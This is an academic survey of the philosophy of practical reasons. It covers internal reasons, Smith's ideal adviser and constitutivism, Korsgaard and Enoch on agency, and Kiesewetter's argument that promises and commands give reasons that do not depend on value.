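John McDowell rejects the fourth step. He thinks someone might come to see a matter correctly through upbringing or something like a conversion, without deliberating. People who think that reasons come from the good can similarly say that the child's life is worth saving, and that the callous man at the pond would see that this gives him a reason if he had been taught to care. Christine Korsgaard questions the fifth step. What deliberation can lead someone to do depends on the principles it includes. Williams didn't show that there are no principles to which every rational agent is committed, and if there are some, deliberation might lead anyone to rescue the child.

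Most people believe that the callous man does have a reason, and this counts against Williams. But as Lillehammer points out in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, an argument that depends entirely on such intuitions will not convince anyone who doesn't share them.

### Smith's fully rational adviser

Michael Smith accepted that reasons depend on deliberation but hoped to show that the callous man has a reason too. According to *The Moral Problem* (1994), you have a reason to do something in your circumstances if and only if your fully rational self would want your actual self to do it in those circumstances. Your fully rational self has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly.

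Smith added another kind of deliberation to Williams's list. We can make our desires more coherent by looking for general desires that make sense of particular ones, much as scientists look for a law that unifies their observations. For example, someone who wants to help an injured cyclist and a lost child may come to want to help people in trouble generally, including people he dislikes. He may also give up a desire that fits badly with the rest.

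Smith used Gary Watson's squash player, who wants to hit his opponent after losing, to explain why the rational self has to be an adviser rather than an example. If the player were fully rational, he would calmly walk over and shake the winner's hand, so if he ought to follow his rational self's example, he has a reason to walk over. But he is so angry that he would hit the winner as soon as he came within reach. A rational self who knew this would advise him to smile from where he is and leave the court, and that does seem to be what he has reason to do.

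The pond example is similar. If you don't know how deep the water is, you have a reason to test it before you jump in. Your fully informed self would already know the depth and would not test it, but would want *you* to.

This improvement may create a problem. Williams began from the idea that people must be able to act for their reasons, and it is unclear how the wishes of a calmer, better informed person could explain what the angry player does. Tubert's *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* defends the adviser model against objections from David Sobel and Robert Johnson, and argues that it can account for internal reasons. But Tubert also thinks it can account for *only* internal reasons, because the adviser is too closely tied to the actual agent's psychology. If so, the callous man's adviser may also be callous.

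### Whether rational agents would agree

Smith has to deny this because of the puzzle that gives *The Moral Problem* its title. Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, describes the puzzle as three claims that are each plausible but seem incompatible: moral judgments express beliefs about objective facts, moral judgments motivate people, and beliefs cannot motivate anyone by themselves. Smith's solution treats a moral judgment as a belief about what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. Someone who has this belief but lacks the matching desire is incoherent, so a rational person who has the belief will also have the desire. But the judgment is about an objective fact only if everyone's rational self would want the same thing.

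Smith also thinks that a reason would be arbitrary if you had it only because of the desires you happened to start with. He therefore holds that all fully rational agents, whatever desires they started with, would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If they would all want a passer-by to save the child, the callous man has the same reason to do this as you do.

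To get this result, Smith needs fully rational agents to converge on something like concern for other people, because convergence alone would not be enough. If fully rational agents each wanted only their own pleasure, they would agree about what kind of thing to pursue, but a stranger would have no reason to save the child unless he would enjoy doing so.

As evidence that they would, Smith cites the way moral argument has brought people to agree about such matters as slavery. This shows that argument can change what people care about. But people who argue with one another usually share a good deal already, including some sympathy for others. Allan Gibbard imagines a version of the emperor Caligula whose main aim is to make people suffer, and whose desires fit together perfectly. More information about suffering would only help him cause it, and the search for coherence might get rid of any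 stray kindness. Smith could say that this Caligula isn't fully rational, but he would have to explain why not. (He has since argued that the nature of agency itself requires certain desires.)

If rational agents would not converge, Smith accepts that there are no normative reasons, because he thinks claims about reasons presuppose convergence. Taken strictly, this means that a single coherent Caligula would deprive you of your reason to save the child, even though your own rational self wants you to save her. This is very hard to believe. Smith could avoid it by making reasons relative to each person's rational self. You would then have a reason to save the child and Caligula might not, so Smith would have to return to Williams's view of the callous man.

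### Does the adviser want the rescue because it is good?

In *Reasons as Premises of Good Reasoning*, Way counts Smith's account as a version of the value-based theory, because Smith thinks we have reason to do what it is desirable to do. But Smith also explains what is desirable by what our fully rational selves would want. This raises a version of Socrates' question from the *Euthyphro*. Does your fully rational self want you to wade in because it is good, or is it good because your fully rational self wants it?

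If the rational self wants the rescue because it is good, the reason gets its authority from the value of the child's life. The rational self is just a reliable guide to that value, as Aristotle's good person is on one reading. If the rescue is good because the rational self wants it, the rational self may seem to want it for no reason.

Smith has a good reply to this last point. The adviser wants the child saved because the child is drowning, and does not have to think about goodness or her own desires. This is the right thing to want because the adviser came to want it by deliberating correctly from full information, so her wish is no more arbitrary than yours.

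But we need to know why deliberation of this kind gives its results any authority. *Swimming Upstream*, a critical article on Smith, asks whether rationality comes before reasons in the order of explanation and argues that his analysis fails. The analysis faces at least a dilemma. If full rationality includes responding correctly to reasons or to value, the account assumes what it is supposed to explain. If it includes only information, imagination and coherence, the account avoids circularity but makes it hard to see what is wrong with Caligula.

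### Reasons as premises of good reasoning

Some philosophers hold that reasons depend on reasoning but don't appeal to an ideal agent. In *What is a reason to act?*, Setiya (2013) holds that a fact is a reason for you to do something when it is a premise for sound reasoning to a desire or motivation to do it, provided that any further premises are available to you. The fact can be a reason even if you don't go through the reasoning or know the fact.

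On Way's version, a fact is a reason for you to do something if there is a good pattern of reasoning from believing that fact, perhaps together with other correct attitudes you have, to doing it. He uses "reasoning" broadly, so you count as reasoning if you see the child and go straight in. The man with the petrol reasons well, but he has no reason to drink because his belief that the bottle contains gin is false. Way thinks a desire for something bad might likewise be incorrect, in which case Caligula's desires would not give him reasons. As Schmidt explains in *Where Reasons and Reasoning Come Apart*, reasons on this sort of view get their normativity from the soundness of the reasoning.

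Way claims that his account has some advantages over value-based theories. It might be good for you to be a little taller, but you don't have reasons to be taller in the way that you have reasons to act, because being taller is not something you can do in light of a consideration. This follows from his account, since nobody can reason their way to being taller. Value-based theories have to add a restriction to get the same result, as Maguire's does. Way can also give the same account of reasons for belief, because evidence is a premise of good reasoning to a belief whether or not the belief has any value.

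Outweighed reasons are harder to account for. The fact that your shoes would stay dry is a reason to walk on, but walking on for that reason would be bad reasoning if you knew a child was drowning. On Setiya's version, the reasoning only has to lead to some motivation to walk on, which a stronger motivation can overcome. Way doubts that this works for beliefs. If Betty says Billy was at home all evening, but several witnesses saw him at the scene of a crime, her word is still some reason to believe he was at home, yet someone reasoning well might feel no inclination to believe it.

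Way's solution is that a good pattern of reasoning can be defeasible. It is good reasoning to conclude that Tweety flies from the fact that Tweety is a bird, unless you also believe that Tweety is a penguin. Similarly, going from "my shoes would stay dry" to walking on is a good pattern, but your belief about the child defeats it. The child's danger outweighs the shoes because it is still good reasoning to wade in when you take the shoes into account, but not to walk on when you take the child into account. This raises a further problem for Smith, because someone who reasons ideally may have no desire left to walk on. We therefore cannot always infer a person's outweighed reasons from what an ideal version of that person would want.

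Hille Paakkunainen, in *The normative-explanatory nexus and the nature of reasons*, tries to derive such a view from Raz's own claim that reasons must be able to explain the actions of rational agents. Paakkunainen thinks this claim, properly understood, means that reasons must be considerations people can take into account in good deliberation. Value alone does not explain this requirement, as the example of Nate's surprise party shows, so Raz has to add it to his claim about value. But if being a reason just is being a premise in good reasoning of a certain sort, it follows immediately. Paakkunainen concludes that the actions we have reason to do may well be valuable, but that their value is not ultimately why we have reason to do them.

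This is a good argument against saying that value is *all* there is to a reason, provided that Paakkunainen is right about the requirement. It is weaker against someone who says that value is the ground of a reason and that being able to deliberate with a fact is only an enabling condition. Paakkunainen's account is simpler, but value could still explain what makes reasoning good. If going from the child's danger to wading in is good reasoning because saving her is good, the reason still gets its authority from the good.

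A consideration may also be a good premise without being a reason. Logins, in *The Explanation View*, discusses John Broome's example of a very reliable newspaper that reports that a minister ought to resign. The minister could reason well from this report to resigning, but the report is not a reason to resign, because it doesn't explain why she ought to. A defender of the reasoning view could answer that the report is a lesser kind of reason, like those that Maguire says only indicate other reasons. But then we need to distinguish premises that only indicate what we ought to do from those that make it what we ought to do, and one way to do that is by appealing to value.

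Logins also describes facts that nobody can reason from. If a child is drowning behind you and you don't know it, that whole fact seems to be a reason to look round. But you can't reason from it, because once you know that she is drowning, it is no longer true that you don't know. A defender can say that only the child's danger is the reason, but this is less convincing than it sounds, because your ignorance is part of why looking round is worthwhile.

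### What makes reasoning good

An account of reasons in terms of good reasoning would be circular if good reasoning were just reasoning that leads people to do what they have reason to do. In *What is Good Reasoning?*, McHugh and Way (2016) consider whether rational coherence could explain good reasoning instead, as Broome has suggested. Believing that you ought to wade in while not intending to is incoherent, so reasoning from that belief to that intention makes you more coherent. But you could also become coherent by thinking, "I'm not going to wade in, so it's fine not to", and giving up the belief, which is terrible reasoning. Broome's later view rules this out by saying that rationality permits some of these steps and prohibits others, but McHugh and Way reply that coherence does not explain which ones.

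In *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), Setiya argues that practical reasoning has no standards apart from those of virtue, according to Silverstein's *The Standards of Practical Reasoning* (2010). On this view, a disposition to reason in a certain way is good if and only if it is a good trait of character, so the child's danger is a reason to wade in if it would move a virtuous person to do so. This makes reasons depend on the goodness of character rather than the goodness of the rescue, much as Foot's and Thompson's views do. Silverstein notes that Setiya doesn't say in detail which traits are virtues. If we ask why it is a virtue to care about drowning strangers, the obvious answer is that their lives matter. In *Reducing Reasons*, Silverstein argues instead that we can pick out sound reasoning in purely descriptive terms.

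McHugh and Way explain good reasoning by fittingness. An attitude is fitting when its object meets the standard for that attitude. It is fitting to fear a charging tiger but not a charging kitten, and a belief is fitting when it is true. Roughly, a pattern of reasoning is good if and only if, and because, other things equal, it leads from fitting attitudes to a fitting attitude. In *What is Reasoning?* they add that this standard applies to reasoning because the point of reasoning is to get fitting attitudes.

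To apply this to action, they borrow Nishi Shah's suggestion that an intention is fitting when the action is permissible. If it is permissible to save the child and you can save her only by wading in, it is permissible to wade in. Reasoning from the end to the means therefore preserves fittingness. "Other things equal" means roughly "normally". Keeping a promise is normally permissible, so reasoning from having promised to meet a friend to intending to meet her is good reasoning, although the need to save the drowning child defeats it.

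McHugh and Way adopt Shah's suggestion only as an illustration, and it causes trouble if we combine it with Way's account of reasons. It is normally permissible to wade in a pond that is open to the public. It would then be good reasoning to move from "this pond is open to the public" to an intention to wade in, and that fact would be a reason to wade in. But it only makes wading in permissible. We could avoid this problem by saying that an intention is fitting when the action is worth doing. The child's danger would then be a reason and the public access would not, but we would be relying on the idea of worth, which looks very much like the idea of the good.

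A similar question arises about desire. McHugh and Way say that it is fitting to want what is worth wanting, which they equate with what is desirable or good. If it is fitting to want the child to live *because* her life is good, fittingness depends on the good. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano suggested the reverse, that to be good is to be something it is fitting to love. Fittingness would then be an alternative to both value and reasons as the foundation. This view would also avoid the buck-passer's problem with the demon who demands admiration.

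A comparison with belief suggests a difficulty for Brentano's order of explanation. It is fitting to believe that the child is drowning because it is true, and not the other way round. If desire works the same way, it is fitting to want her to live because it is good that she live. A defender of fittingness can reply that wanting her to live is fitting because of what she would experience and do if she lived, without her survival first having to be good. Scanlon says much the same about reasons. Someone who takes value as basic will answer, as before, that those facts make the desire fitting because they make her survival good.

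## Reasons as requirements of being an agent at all

If reasons depend on good reasoning, something has to make the reasoning good. Constitutivists look for this in agency itself, holding that some norms bind every agent because meeting them is part of acting. Anyone who plays chess, for example, has to move bishops diagonally because that is part of the game. If acting has rules of this kind, they bind everyone who acts, including a callous man walking past the pond.

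### Korsgaard's challenge to the value-based view

Suppose the pond is deep and the rescue will probably kill you. You agree that the child's life is worth saving, and even that morality requires you to try, but you ask whether you really have to. Korsgaard calls this the normative question in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), lectures she expanded into a 1996 book. Someone who asks it wants a justification of morality, not an explanation of how people came to be moral. Bernard Mandeville, an eighteenth-century satirist, wrote that politicians had invented virtue to keep people in line. That might explain moral practices well, but nobody who believed it would give up what she most wanted for morality's sake.

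Korsgaard thinks that realists cannot answer the normative question. By realists she means philosophers who hold that facts about what is good, or about what we have reason to do, exist independently of our procedures for working out what to do. A realist can remind you that a rescue would save a life. This helps if you doubt that the rescue is good, but not if you doubt that its goodness has any claim on you. If you keep asking why you must do it, Korsgaard says, the realist declares that some things are normative in themselves, and so ends the regress "by fiat".

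Korsgaard compares the realist's reasoning to the argument that God must exist because something has to exist necessarily. David Hume replied that, for all the argument shows, the necessary thing could be matter or the sun. The realist similarly reasons that if there are any obligations, some actions must be necessary, and then attributes that necessity to the duties he already believed in. Korsgaard adds that people believe in objective values because they are already confident that they have obligations, so those values cannot restore their confidence once they have lost it.

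This challenge applies to Scanlon and Parfit as much as to Maguire, because Korsgaard counts belief in irreducible facts about reasons as a form of realism. Her own target is Thomas Nagel, who thinks that pain plainly gives us a reason to get rid of it. She answers that pain hurts partly because we are inclined to fight certain sensations, and that this inclination is a natural means of taking care of ourselves, not a reason to do so. This is hard to accept because, on her view, an inclination is not a reason until we endorse it, and the obvious ground for endorsing the inclination to fight pain is that pain is bad.

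Korsgaard still accepts that there are truths about reasons. If you decide to reach the child, you have a reason to wade in, and few people think this requires a special fact about the value of means. Following Kant, she explains this reason by what it is to will something. To will an end, rather than merely wish for it, is to set yourself to bring it about, which involves taking the available means. She hopes to derive moral reasons from the nature of the will in a similar way.

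### From reflection to self-constitution

Korsgaard's argument runs through the lectures and a later book, *Self-Constitution* (2009). It has six main steps:

1. People can step back from their desires. You may notice that you want to keep your shoes dry and ask whether this is a reason to walk on.
2. While you are asking, the desire alone cannot settle what you do. You have to endorse it or reject it, and a consideration is a reason if it survives this scrutiny.
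3. To endorse or reject a desire, you need a principle. If the principle came from outside your will, you could ask why you should follow it. The will must therefore give itself a law, and all this requires is that you act on principles you could will as laws. This is Kant's categorical imperative.
4. The categorical imperative does not say whose interests the law must take into account. That depends on your practical identity, a description under which you value yourself, such as "friend", "doctor" or "Christian". Your reasons express your identity, and your obligations rule out what you cannot do without losing it.
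5. You could give up most of these identities, but you need *some* practical identity, because you are a reflective animal that cannot act without reasons. If any of your identities matters, it must matter that creatures like you live by such identities. In treating anything as a reason, you therefore value your own humanity.
6. Acting on principles you can will as laws also makes you a single agent. If you gave in to each desire as it arose, your movements would come from forces in you and not from you as a whole. In acting, you constitute yourself as an agent, and the categorical imperative is a standard you must at least be trying to meet.

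The last step relies on an Aristotelian idea. A house that lets in the rain is a bad house, and this standard isn't imposed from outside, because giving shelter is part of what makes something a house. Korsgaard thinks a bad action is likewise defective as an action. Porter quotes her examples of people who go out to vote in bad weather or telephone relatives they would rather avoid. Korsgaard takes the pressure they feel to be the work of holding themselves together as agents.

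The argument depends most on its fifth step. Before that step, reasons vary with identities, so a man who values himself mainly as a well-dressed gentleman might have more reason to protect his shoes than to save the child. Scanlon objects that an identity gives someone reasons only if he has good reason to adopt it. A hired killer, for example, may take great pride in his work without having any reason to do it. Korsgaard can answer that nobody adopts the identity of a human being. If the fifth step works, everyone has at least one identity that they cannot reasonably give up.

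However, a thing can be a source of value without being valuable. Thirst, for example, makes water worth having without being worth having itself. Korsgaard would reply that people can take steps to end their thirst, whereas they cannot act at all while denying that their own choices matter. This may show that they have to *treat* their humanity as valuable, but it does not yet show that their humanity is valuable.

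The fifth step also assumes that humanity is the source of value. Korsgaard takes this from Kant, who reasoned that things are important because they are important to us, and that we must therefore take ourselves to be important. But anyone who thinks the child's life is worth saving, whether or not it is important to any passer-by, will reject Kant's first claim. So the argument cannot persuade a value theorist who has not already accepted Korsgaard's challenge to realism.

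### From your own humanity to the child's

Even if you must value your own humanity, you may have no reason to value the child's. Korsgaard concedes that consistency alone does not give you one. It requires you to admit that the child's humanity is a source of reasons for *her*, as yours is for you, but not that her reasons are also reasons for you. And it would give you, at most, an obligation to yourself to treat the child well, not an obligation to the child.

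Korsgaard answers that reasons are no more private than meanings. She draws on Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that no one else could in principle understand. If you know English, you can hardly hear English words as mere noise. If someone calls your name and you walk on, you are ignoring that person, and you will probably feel that you owe an excuse. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did this to you. You realise that you would resent it and think the other person was obliged to stop. If your objections can oblige others, the stranger's objections can oblige you, since you are each just a person.

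This describes well how people treat one another, but someone can understand a demand without sharing the reason behind it. A soldier who overhears the enemy's commander order an advance understands the order but has no reason to help carry it out. Korsgaard could say that this case is special because the soldier has reasons to resist, and that we normally need a reason to *ignore* other people. She may be right about what is normal, but an egoist can regard this as a fact about human psychology. The example of the tormentor seems stronger, because it appeals to what he would think if he were the victim. But it works only if he already accepts that his own suffering would give other people a reason to stop. Most of us do accept this, and a value theorist can explain why by saying that suffering is bad, whoever suffers it.

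### Smith's ideal agent

Smith has also come to look for moral reasons in the nature of agency. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls his approach of thirty years earlier, which relied on an ideal adviser and on agreement among rational people, a dead end. He now starts from the claim that agents are distinctive in having and exercising the capacities to know what the world is like and to satisfy their desires in it.

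The difficulty he hopes to overcome comes from Hume. Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, imagines a man who tortures a baby just for fun. The man knows exactly what he is doing, and having fun is all he ultimately wants. On Hume's view, nothing need be wrong with his reasoning, because desires for ends do not represent the world and so cannot misrepresent it. Smith needs to show that some desires for ends are nevertheless part of being a good agent. His argument is roughly as follows:

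1. Once we know what agents do, we can say what it is to do it well, as we can with toasters. An ideal agent has both capacities to the full and exercises them reliably, whatever else she happens to want.
2. The two capacities can conflict. A mother who badly wants to believe that her son is innocent could satisfy that desire by ignoring the evidence, but she would then know less about the world.
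3. To be reliable, an ideal agent must therefore have a strong desire not to interfere with her own exercise of these capacities.
4. Thinking and acting take time. Someone halfway through a long proof depends on what she did earlier and on what she will do later. So an ideal agent also wants to help her future self to have these capacities, and not to interfere with her future self's use of them.
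5. She depends on other agents too, and nothing about being an agent justifies caring only about herself. She therefore wants to help all agents to have these capacities, and not to interfere with their use of them.
6. You have reason to do what your ideal counterpart would want you to do, so you have reason to help other agents and not to interfere with them.

In the pond case, the reason to rescue the child depends mostly on the desire to help, because walking past does not interfere with the child. Some constitutivists, like the one considered in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (2016), derive only requirements not to interfere with others' rational agency, and these do not rule out walking past.

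As in Korsgaard's argument, the step from oneself to other people is doubtful. An ideal agent may need other people's help, but it does not follow that she must want to help *them*, especially if they are too weak to do anything for her. Smith can reply that caring about her future self but not about them would be arbitrary. But according to the third and fourth steps, she cares about her future self because doing so protects her own agency, and helping a stranger's child may do nothing to protect it.

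The last step raises the different question of why an ordinary person should care what an ideal agent would want. In *A Limited Defense of Smith's Constitutivism*, Lindeman reports Michael Bukowski's objections that Smith cannot defend several of the premises about an ideal agent's desires, and cannot use his earlier work to show that those desires matter for the rest of us. Lindeman thinks that Smith can do both.

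### Why be an agent?

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, argues that no account of this kind could explain why reasons bind us, whatever it says agency involves. The rules of chess bind you only if you have a reason to play chess, and the rules do not supply that reason. Enoch imagines someone who tells Korsgaard that he is happy to be a "shmagent". A shmagent is very like an agent but does not aim to constitute himself, and what he does is very like action. If Korsgaard tells him that he is not really acting, he can ask why he should act. Enoch thinks the standards of agency do not bind him unless he has a reason to be an agent. If he does have one, it cannot come from those standards, so constitutivism does not explain all reasons.

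The usual reply is that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, gives two grounds for this. Agency covers every other activity, since anyone who plays chess, or decides to stop, is acting. And you can ask whether to play chess without playing it, but asking whether to be an agent is already an exercise of agency, because asking for reasons is part of what agents do. Even someone who wonders whether to kill himself is weighing reasons as an agent. There can be creatures that are wholly indifferent to the standards of agency, but they cannot raise objections. Ferrero compares such a creature making the sounds of the shmagent's speech to a parrot reciting words it had learned.

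Enoch answers that a person who cannot leave the game can still play it half-heartedly or under protest, without accepting its aims as his own. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess might follow the rules without caring whether he wins. Enoch also argues that proving that no sceptic about reasons could exist would not prove scepticism false.

Ferrero replies that the prisoner is only pretending to play chess, and that pretending is itself an action. Someone who went through the motions of agency on purpose would be a real agent, so the comparison fails. This seems right about *pretending* to be an agent, but Enoch's objection doesn't depend on pretence. An ordinary agent can grant that she cannot help trying to constitute herself and still ask whether this gives her a reason to do it well. Her question differs from that of a suicidal person, who asks whether to go on being an agent.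 Ferrero allows that agency might fail to justify itself when agents reflect on it. He also accepts that constitutivism may disarm some sceptics without refuting them, and he thinks this is enough.

Inescapability does not seem to be what constitutivists need. We cannot escape our tendency to favour our own interests either, but that does not make it right to favour them. Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could ground reasons for agents even if nobody has a reason to *be* an agent. This is plausible, since someone who became a parent by accident has a parent's reasons to care for the child, even if he had no reason to become one. Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), similarly argues that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from.

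A constitutivist could say that a reason just is a consideration that we should act on by the standards of agency. The shmagent who asks for a reason to be an agent would then already be appealing to those standards. This answers Enoch's regress, but only as a value theorist answers Korsgaard's, by saying what a reason is. We would then have to judge the account by whether it implies that people have the reasons they seem to have.

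### A coherent Caligula

Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, agrees with Korsgaard that reasons depend on the standpoint of someone who values things, but she denies that this standpoint has any moral content of its own. Valuing something involves standards. If you claim to value the child's survival above all but won't take any step you know is necessary for it, you don't really value it above all. But these standards only determine what follows from what you already value, so according to Street, what you have reason to do depends on the values you happen to start with.

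Street accepts what this implies about Gibbard's cruel but coherent Caligula. If nothing in his outlook counts against torturing people, he has reason to torture them. We can still call him cruel, and our own values give us every reason to stop him. Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a similar figure, invented by Parfit, who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. If he is completely coherent, he may have no reason to avoid agony next Tuesday. Street suggests that such people seem strange to us partly because they would be so unlike any real human being.

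Caligula is a problem for Korsgaard's fifth step. He reflects on his desires, endorses them and lives by a conception of himself, perhaps as an artist of suffering. Korsgaard says that he must also value his own humanity. He could reply that his capacity to value things is useful because it helps him cause suffering, and that he would gladly give it up to cause more. This outlook is horrible, but it is hard to find a contradiction in it. He also seems unified as an agent, since few people organise their lives so completely around one principle.

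If Street is right that valuing does not commit anyone to more than this, constitutivists face a dilemma. If they build concern for others into agency, Caligula can ask why he should be that sort of agent. If they describe agency so thinly that Caligula plainly counts as an agent, it gives him no reason to spare anyone. Street takes the second option and accepts that conclusion. But most people are much more confident that Caligula has a reason not to torture his victims than they are in any theory about what agency involves.

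### Asking for a reason beyond all reasons

The value theorist can explain what is wrong with Caligula's outlook simply by saying that suffering is bad. But Korsgaard will ask why its badness should bind Caligula, or why the value of the child's life should bind you.

One reply is that anyone who asks this question wants a reason beyond all reasons. Porter finds this reply in Aquinas, who held that only the goodness of an end could give us a reason to pursue it. If someone asks why he should pursue what is worth pursuing, we cannot answer him, because any further consideration would raise the same question. H. A. Prichard, an Oxford philosopher of the early twentieth century, made a similar point about the question "Why should I be moral?" Answering that it is your duty is circular, and answering that it will make you happy is irrelevant.

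Korsgaard will say that this is the realist's fiat again. But her own account also stops somewhere, at the authority of your own mind and will, which she says is "beyond question and does not need to be established". She argues that you have to rely on this authority even to raise the question, so she has not simply chosen a convenient place to stop. This is an appeal to inescapability, and Enoch's objection shows why inescapability is not enough for authority. A value theorist can also agree with Raz that agents have to be able to recognise and respond to reasons, without accepting that this ability is what makes something a reason.

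The two accounts also differ in that Korsgaard grounds your reason to rescue the child in self-constitution, which is a fact about you, whereas the value theorist grounds it in the worth of the child's life. Korsgaard need not say that you should rescue the child *in order to* hold yourself together, because she can treat self-constitution as the ground of the reason and not as the reason itself. But the value theorist's explanation of why the drowning matters still seems much closer to the truth.

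Aquinas's reply answers someone who asks why he should pursue what is worth pursuing, but not someone who agrees that the child's life is good for her and asks why it is worth pursuing *for him*. That her life is good without qualification, and therefore worth saving for anyone who can save it, is a further claim, which Foot, Kraut and Korsgaard all reject.

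## Promises, commands and property as reasons without prior value

Jonathan Dancy gives an example that is harder for the value-based theory to explain than the pond case, where rescuing the drowning child is plainly worth doing. A father promises his children that if they do their homework without fuss, he will tie his right shoelace before his left on alternate days. Once they have done it, he seems to have a reason to tie the right one first on those days, because he promised, even though doing so does nobody any good. If he does have a reason, there can be a reason to do something that has no value, and the theory is false.

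The example relies on the principle that anyone who makes a valid promise has an obligation, and therefore a reason, to keep it. A promise is not valid if, for example, someone obtained it by threats or deceit. Kiesewetter follows Raz in arguing that people who promise sincerely have to accept this principle, since it would be paradoxical to say "I promise to do it, but I have no reason to." Under the principle, other reasons can still outweigh the reason to keep a promise.

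A defender of the value-based theory might say that tying the shoelaces in the promised order does have value, because the children find it funny. On this view, a promise binds only if the person who receives it wants it kept or would benefit. Kiesewetter answers that people sometimes accept a promise only out of politeness, or to prove that the other person is unreliable. They can also be wrong about what would benefit them. Suppose a father promises to buy his children a liquorice stick to avoid a scene on the way to nursery school, although he knows they don't like liquorice. They can still demand it, and he has to keep his promise unless they release him. The example isn't perfect, because the children may be upset if they go without, but it seems that they could hold him to his promise even if they would soon forget about it.

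### Whether keeping a promise is good in itself

A more plausible reply is that the father's promise changes the value of what he does. Tying his right shoelace first was worthless before he promised, but now it is a way of keeping a promise, and keeping promises is good. If so, the example does not show that someone can have a reason to do something worthless.

Kiesewetter accepts that keeping a promise is good, but asks what makes it good. It often preserves trust or meets expectations. However, a man whom nobody trusts may raise no expectations when he makes a promise, and it still binds him. Keeping an invalid promise can also meet someone's expectations. So neither trust nor expectations can explain the reason that valid promises always give. Kiesewetter thinks that only one good feature belongs to every act of keeping a valid promise and to no other act, namely that it fulfils the obligation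 the promise created. He then argues as follows:

1. Keeping a promise is good partly because there is an obligation to keep it.
2. That obligation consists partly in a reason to keep the promise.
3. If something is a part of what explains a fact, that fact cannot in turn explain it.
4. So the goodness of keeping a promise cannot explain why there is a reason to keep it.

This argument challenges the value-based theory's claim that we have reasons to act because the acts are good. The father may have a reason to tie his right shoelace first exactly when doing so is good, but the act can be good in this way only if he already has the reason. The argument therefore does not depend on finding a reason without any value.

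The third premise rules out circular explanations, and Kiesewetter thinks it is hard to deny. A critic could suggest that some part of the obligation other than the reason makes keeping the promise good, but it is hard to see what would be good about fulfilling an obligation apart from doing what one had reason to do.

### Ways of resisting the argument

A value theorist might reply that obligations do not consist even partly in reasons. Legal obligations may not, since a law can require something that nobody has any reason to do. If moral obligations were similar, the father's obligation would be a fact that gives him a reason, as the fact that something would hurt gives him a reason to avoid it. Kiesewetter does not understand what would make a moral obligation binding in itself if it did not involve reasons. He adds that the reply would not help much, because if the obligation still explains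 why keeping the promise is good, that goodness cannot explain the obligation. The value theorist could then still claim that reasons depend on value, but would have to give up the claim that obligations do.

Rowland suggests replying instead that a reason for an action is something that makes the action good. On this view, if keeping the promise is good because the father promised, or because he is obligated, then his promise or his obligation is his reason. But if the obligation makes it good, and the obligation already includes a reason, Kiesewetter's problem returns. The reply works only if the promise makes the act good without first making it obligatory.

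In that case, keeping a promise would be a basic way of being good, like being pleasant, and we wouldn't need to appeal to anything else to explain why it is good. Kiesewetter finds this much less plausible for promises than for pleasure, and he supports his doubt with a puzzle raised by Holly Smith. If every kept promise adds something good to the world, you have a reason to promise things you were going to do anyway. You could do some good every morning by promising a friend that you will brush your teeth, which is absurd. Kiesewetter's explanation is that we should respect the value of fulfilling obligations rather than produce as much of it as possible. Many people think, for instance, that you should keep a promise even if breaking it would prevent two other people from breaking theirs.

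The puzzle is a serious problem for Maguire, who thinks that we have reason to promote whatever is valuable. It is less serious for Wedgwood, who locates the value in the action itself and could say that keeping a promise is good without implying that we have reason to make more promises. Smith's own solution is that breaking a promise is bad but keeping one has no positive value. Kiesewetter objects that the value-based theory would then give us no reason to keep a promise, only a reason not to break it. That objection seems weak, because if keeping a promise is the only way to avoid breaking it, the reason not to break it should also be a reason to keep it. But Smith's solution does not remove the original difficulty, because we can still ask what is always bad about breaking a promise, and the natural answer is that it violates an obligation.

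Babaei (2025), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Normative Reason*, defends the value-based theory against Kiesewetter partly by appealing to the desire to avoid other people's blame and to nearness to God. Avoiding blame seems unlikely to explain the obligation to keep a promise, since nobody will blame the father if the children never look at his shoes. People also usually blame someone for breaking a promise because they think he ought to have kept it. Nearness to God does not depend on who is watching, but if God cares about promises because people are obligated to keep them, this value also presupposes the obligation. Babaei also conditionally defends the value that consists in fulfilling an obligation. Kiesewetter already accepts that this value exists, so the defence succeeds only if the value can explain the obligation as well as depend on it.

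### The captain and the bicycle

Promising is a normative power, an ability to create or remove obligations by communicating the intention to do so. People also exercise normative powers when they give orders to subordinates or allow someone into their house. Kiesewetter calls the reasons people create this way choice-dependent. If you enjoy cake and have promised to bake one, you have a reason that comes from what baking it would bring you and a further reason that comes from your choice to make the promise. Since people can make such choices about worthless actions too, Kiesewetter expects the argument about promises to apply to normative powers in general.

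He illustrates this with a captain who orders her sailors to put on their rain gear because she believes it will rain. She is wrong, and wearing the gear does no good. The sailors may even have information that makes rain seem unlikely. A captain's authority has limits, and she could not validly order her sailors to kill themselves. But if she has legitimate authority over them and this order is within its limits, they seem to have an obligation to obey.

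Raz's service conception of authority, which holds that authorities serve people by helping them do what they already have reason to do, explains why a captain might have such authority. The sailors have reason to stay well and keep the ship afloat, whatever anyone tells them. If they are likely to do this better by following the captain's orders than by each working out what to do, she normally has authority over them. Her orders then replace their own assessment of the relevant reasons. If they had reason to obey an order only after judging it to be good, there would be little point in having a captain. Raz therefore thinks that an authority's decisions must be "binding even if mistaken".

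The service conception justifies authority by the good of following it, but Kiesewetter argues that this supports the value-based theory only if each order has to do good. The sailors would then have to estimate whether each order improved their chances of acting on their reasons, which is the work the captain was supposed to save them. If only a general policy of obeying her has to improve their chances, a particular order can bind them even when obeying it is not likely to do any good.

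A value theorist can resist Kiesewetter's step from what the sailors would have to find out to what gives them a reason. She could say that following the captain is a sensible policy, and that it is reasonable for the sailors to put on their rain gear, but that a mistaken order gives them no reason to do so, just as a floating doll gives a passer-by no reason to plunge into a pond. This position is consistent, but it implies that mistaken orders only seem to bind, which Raz denied.

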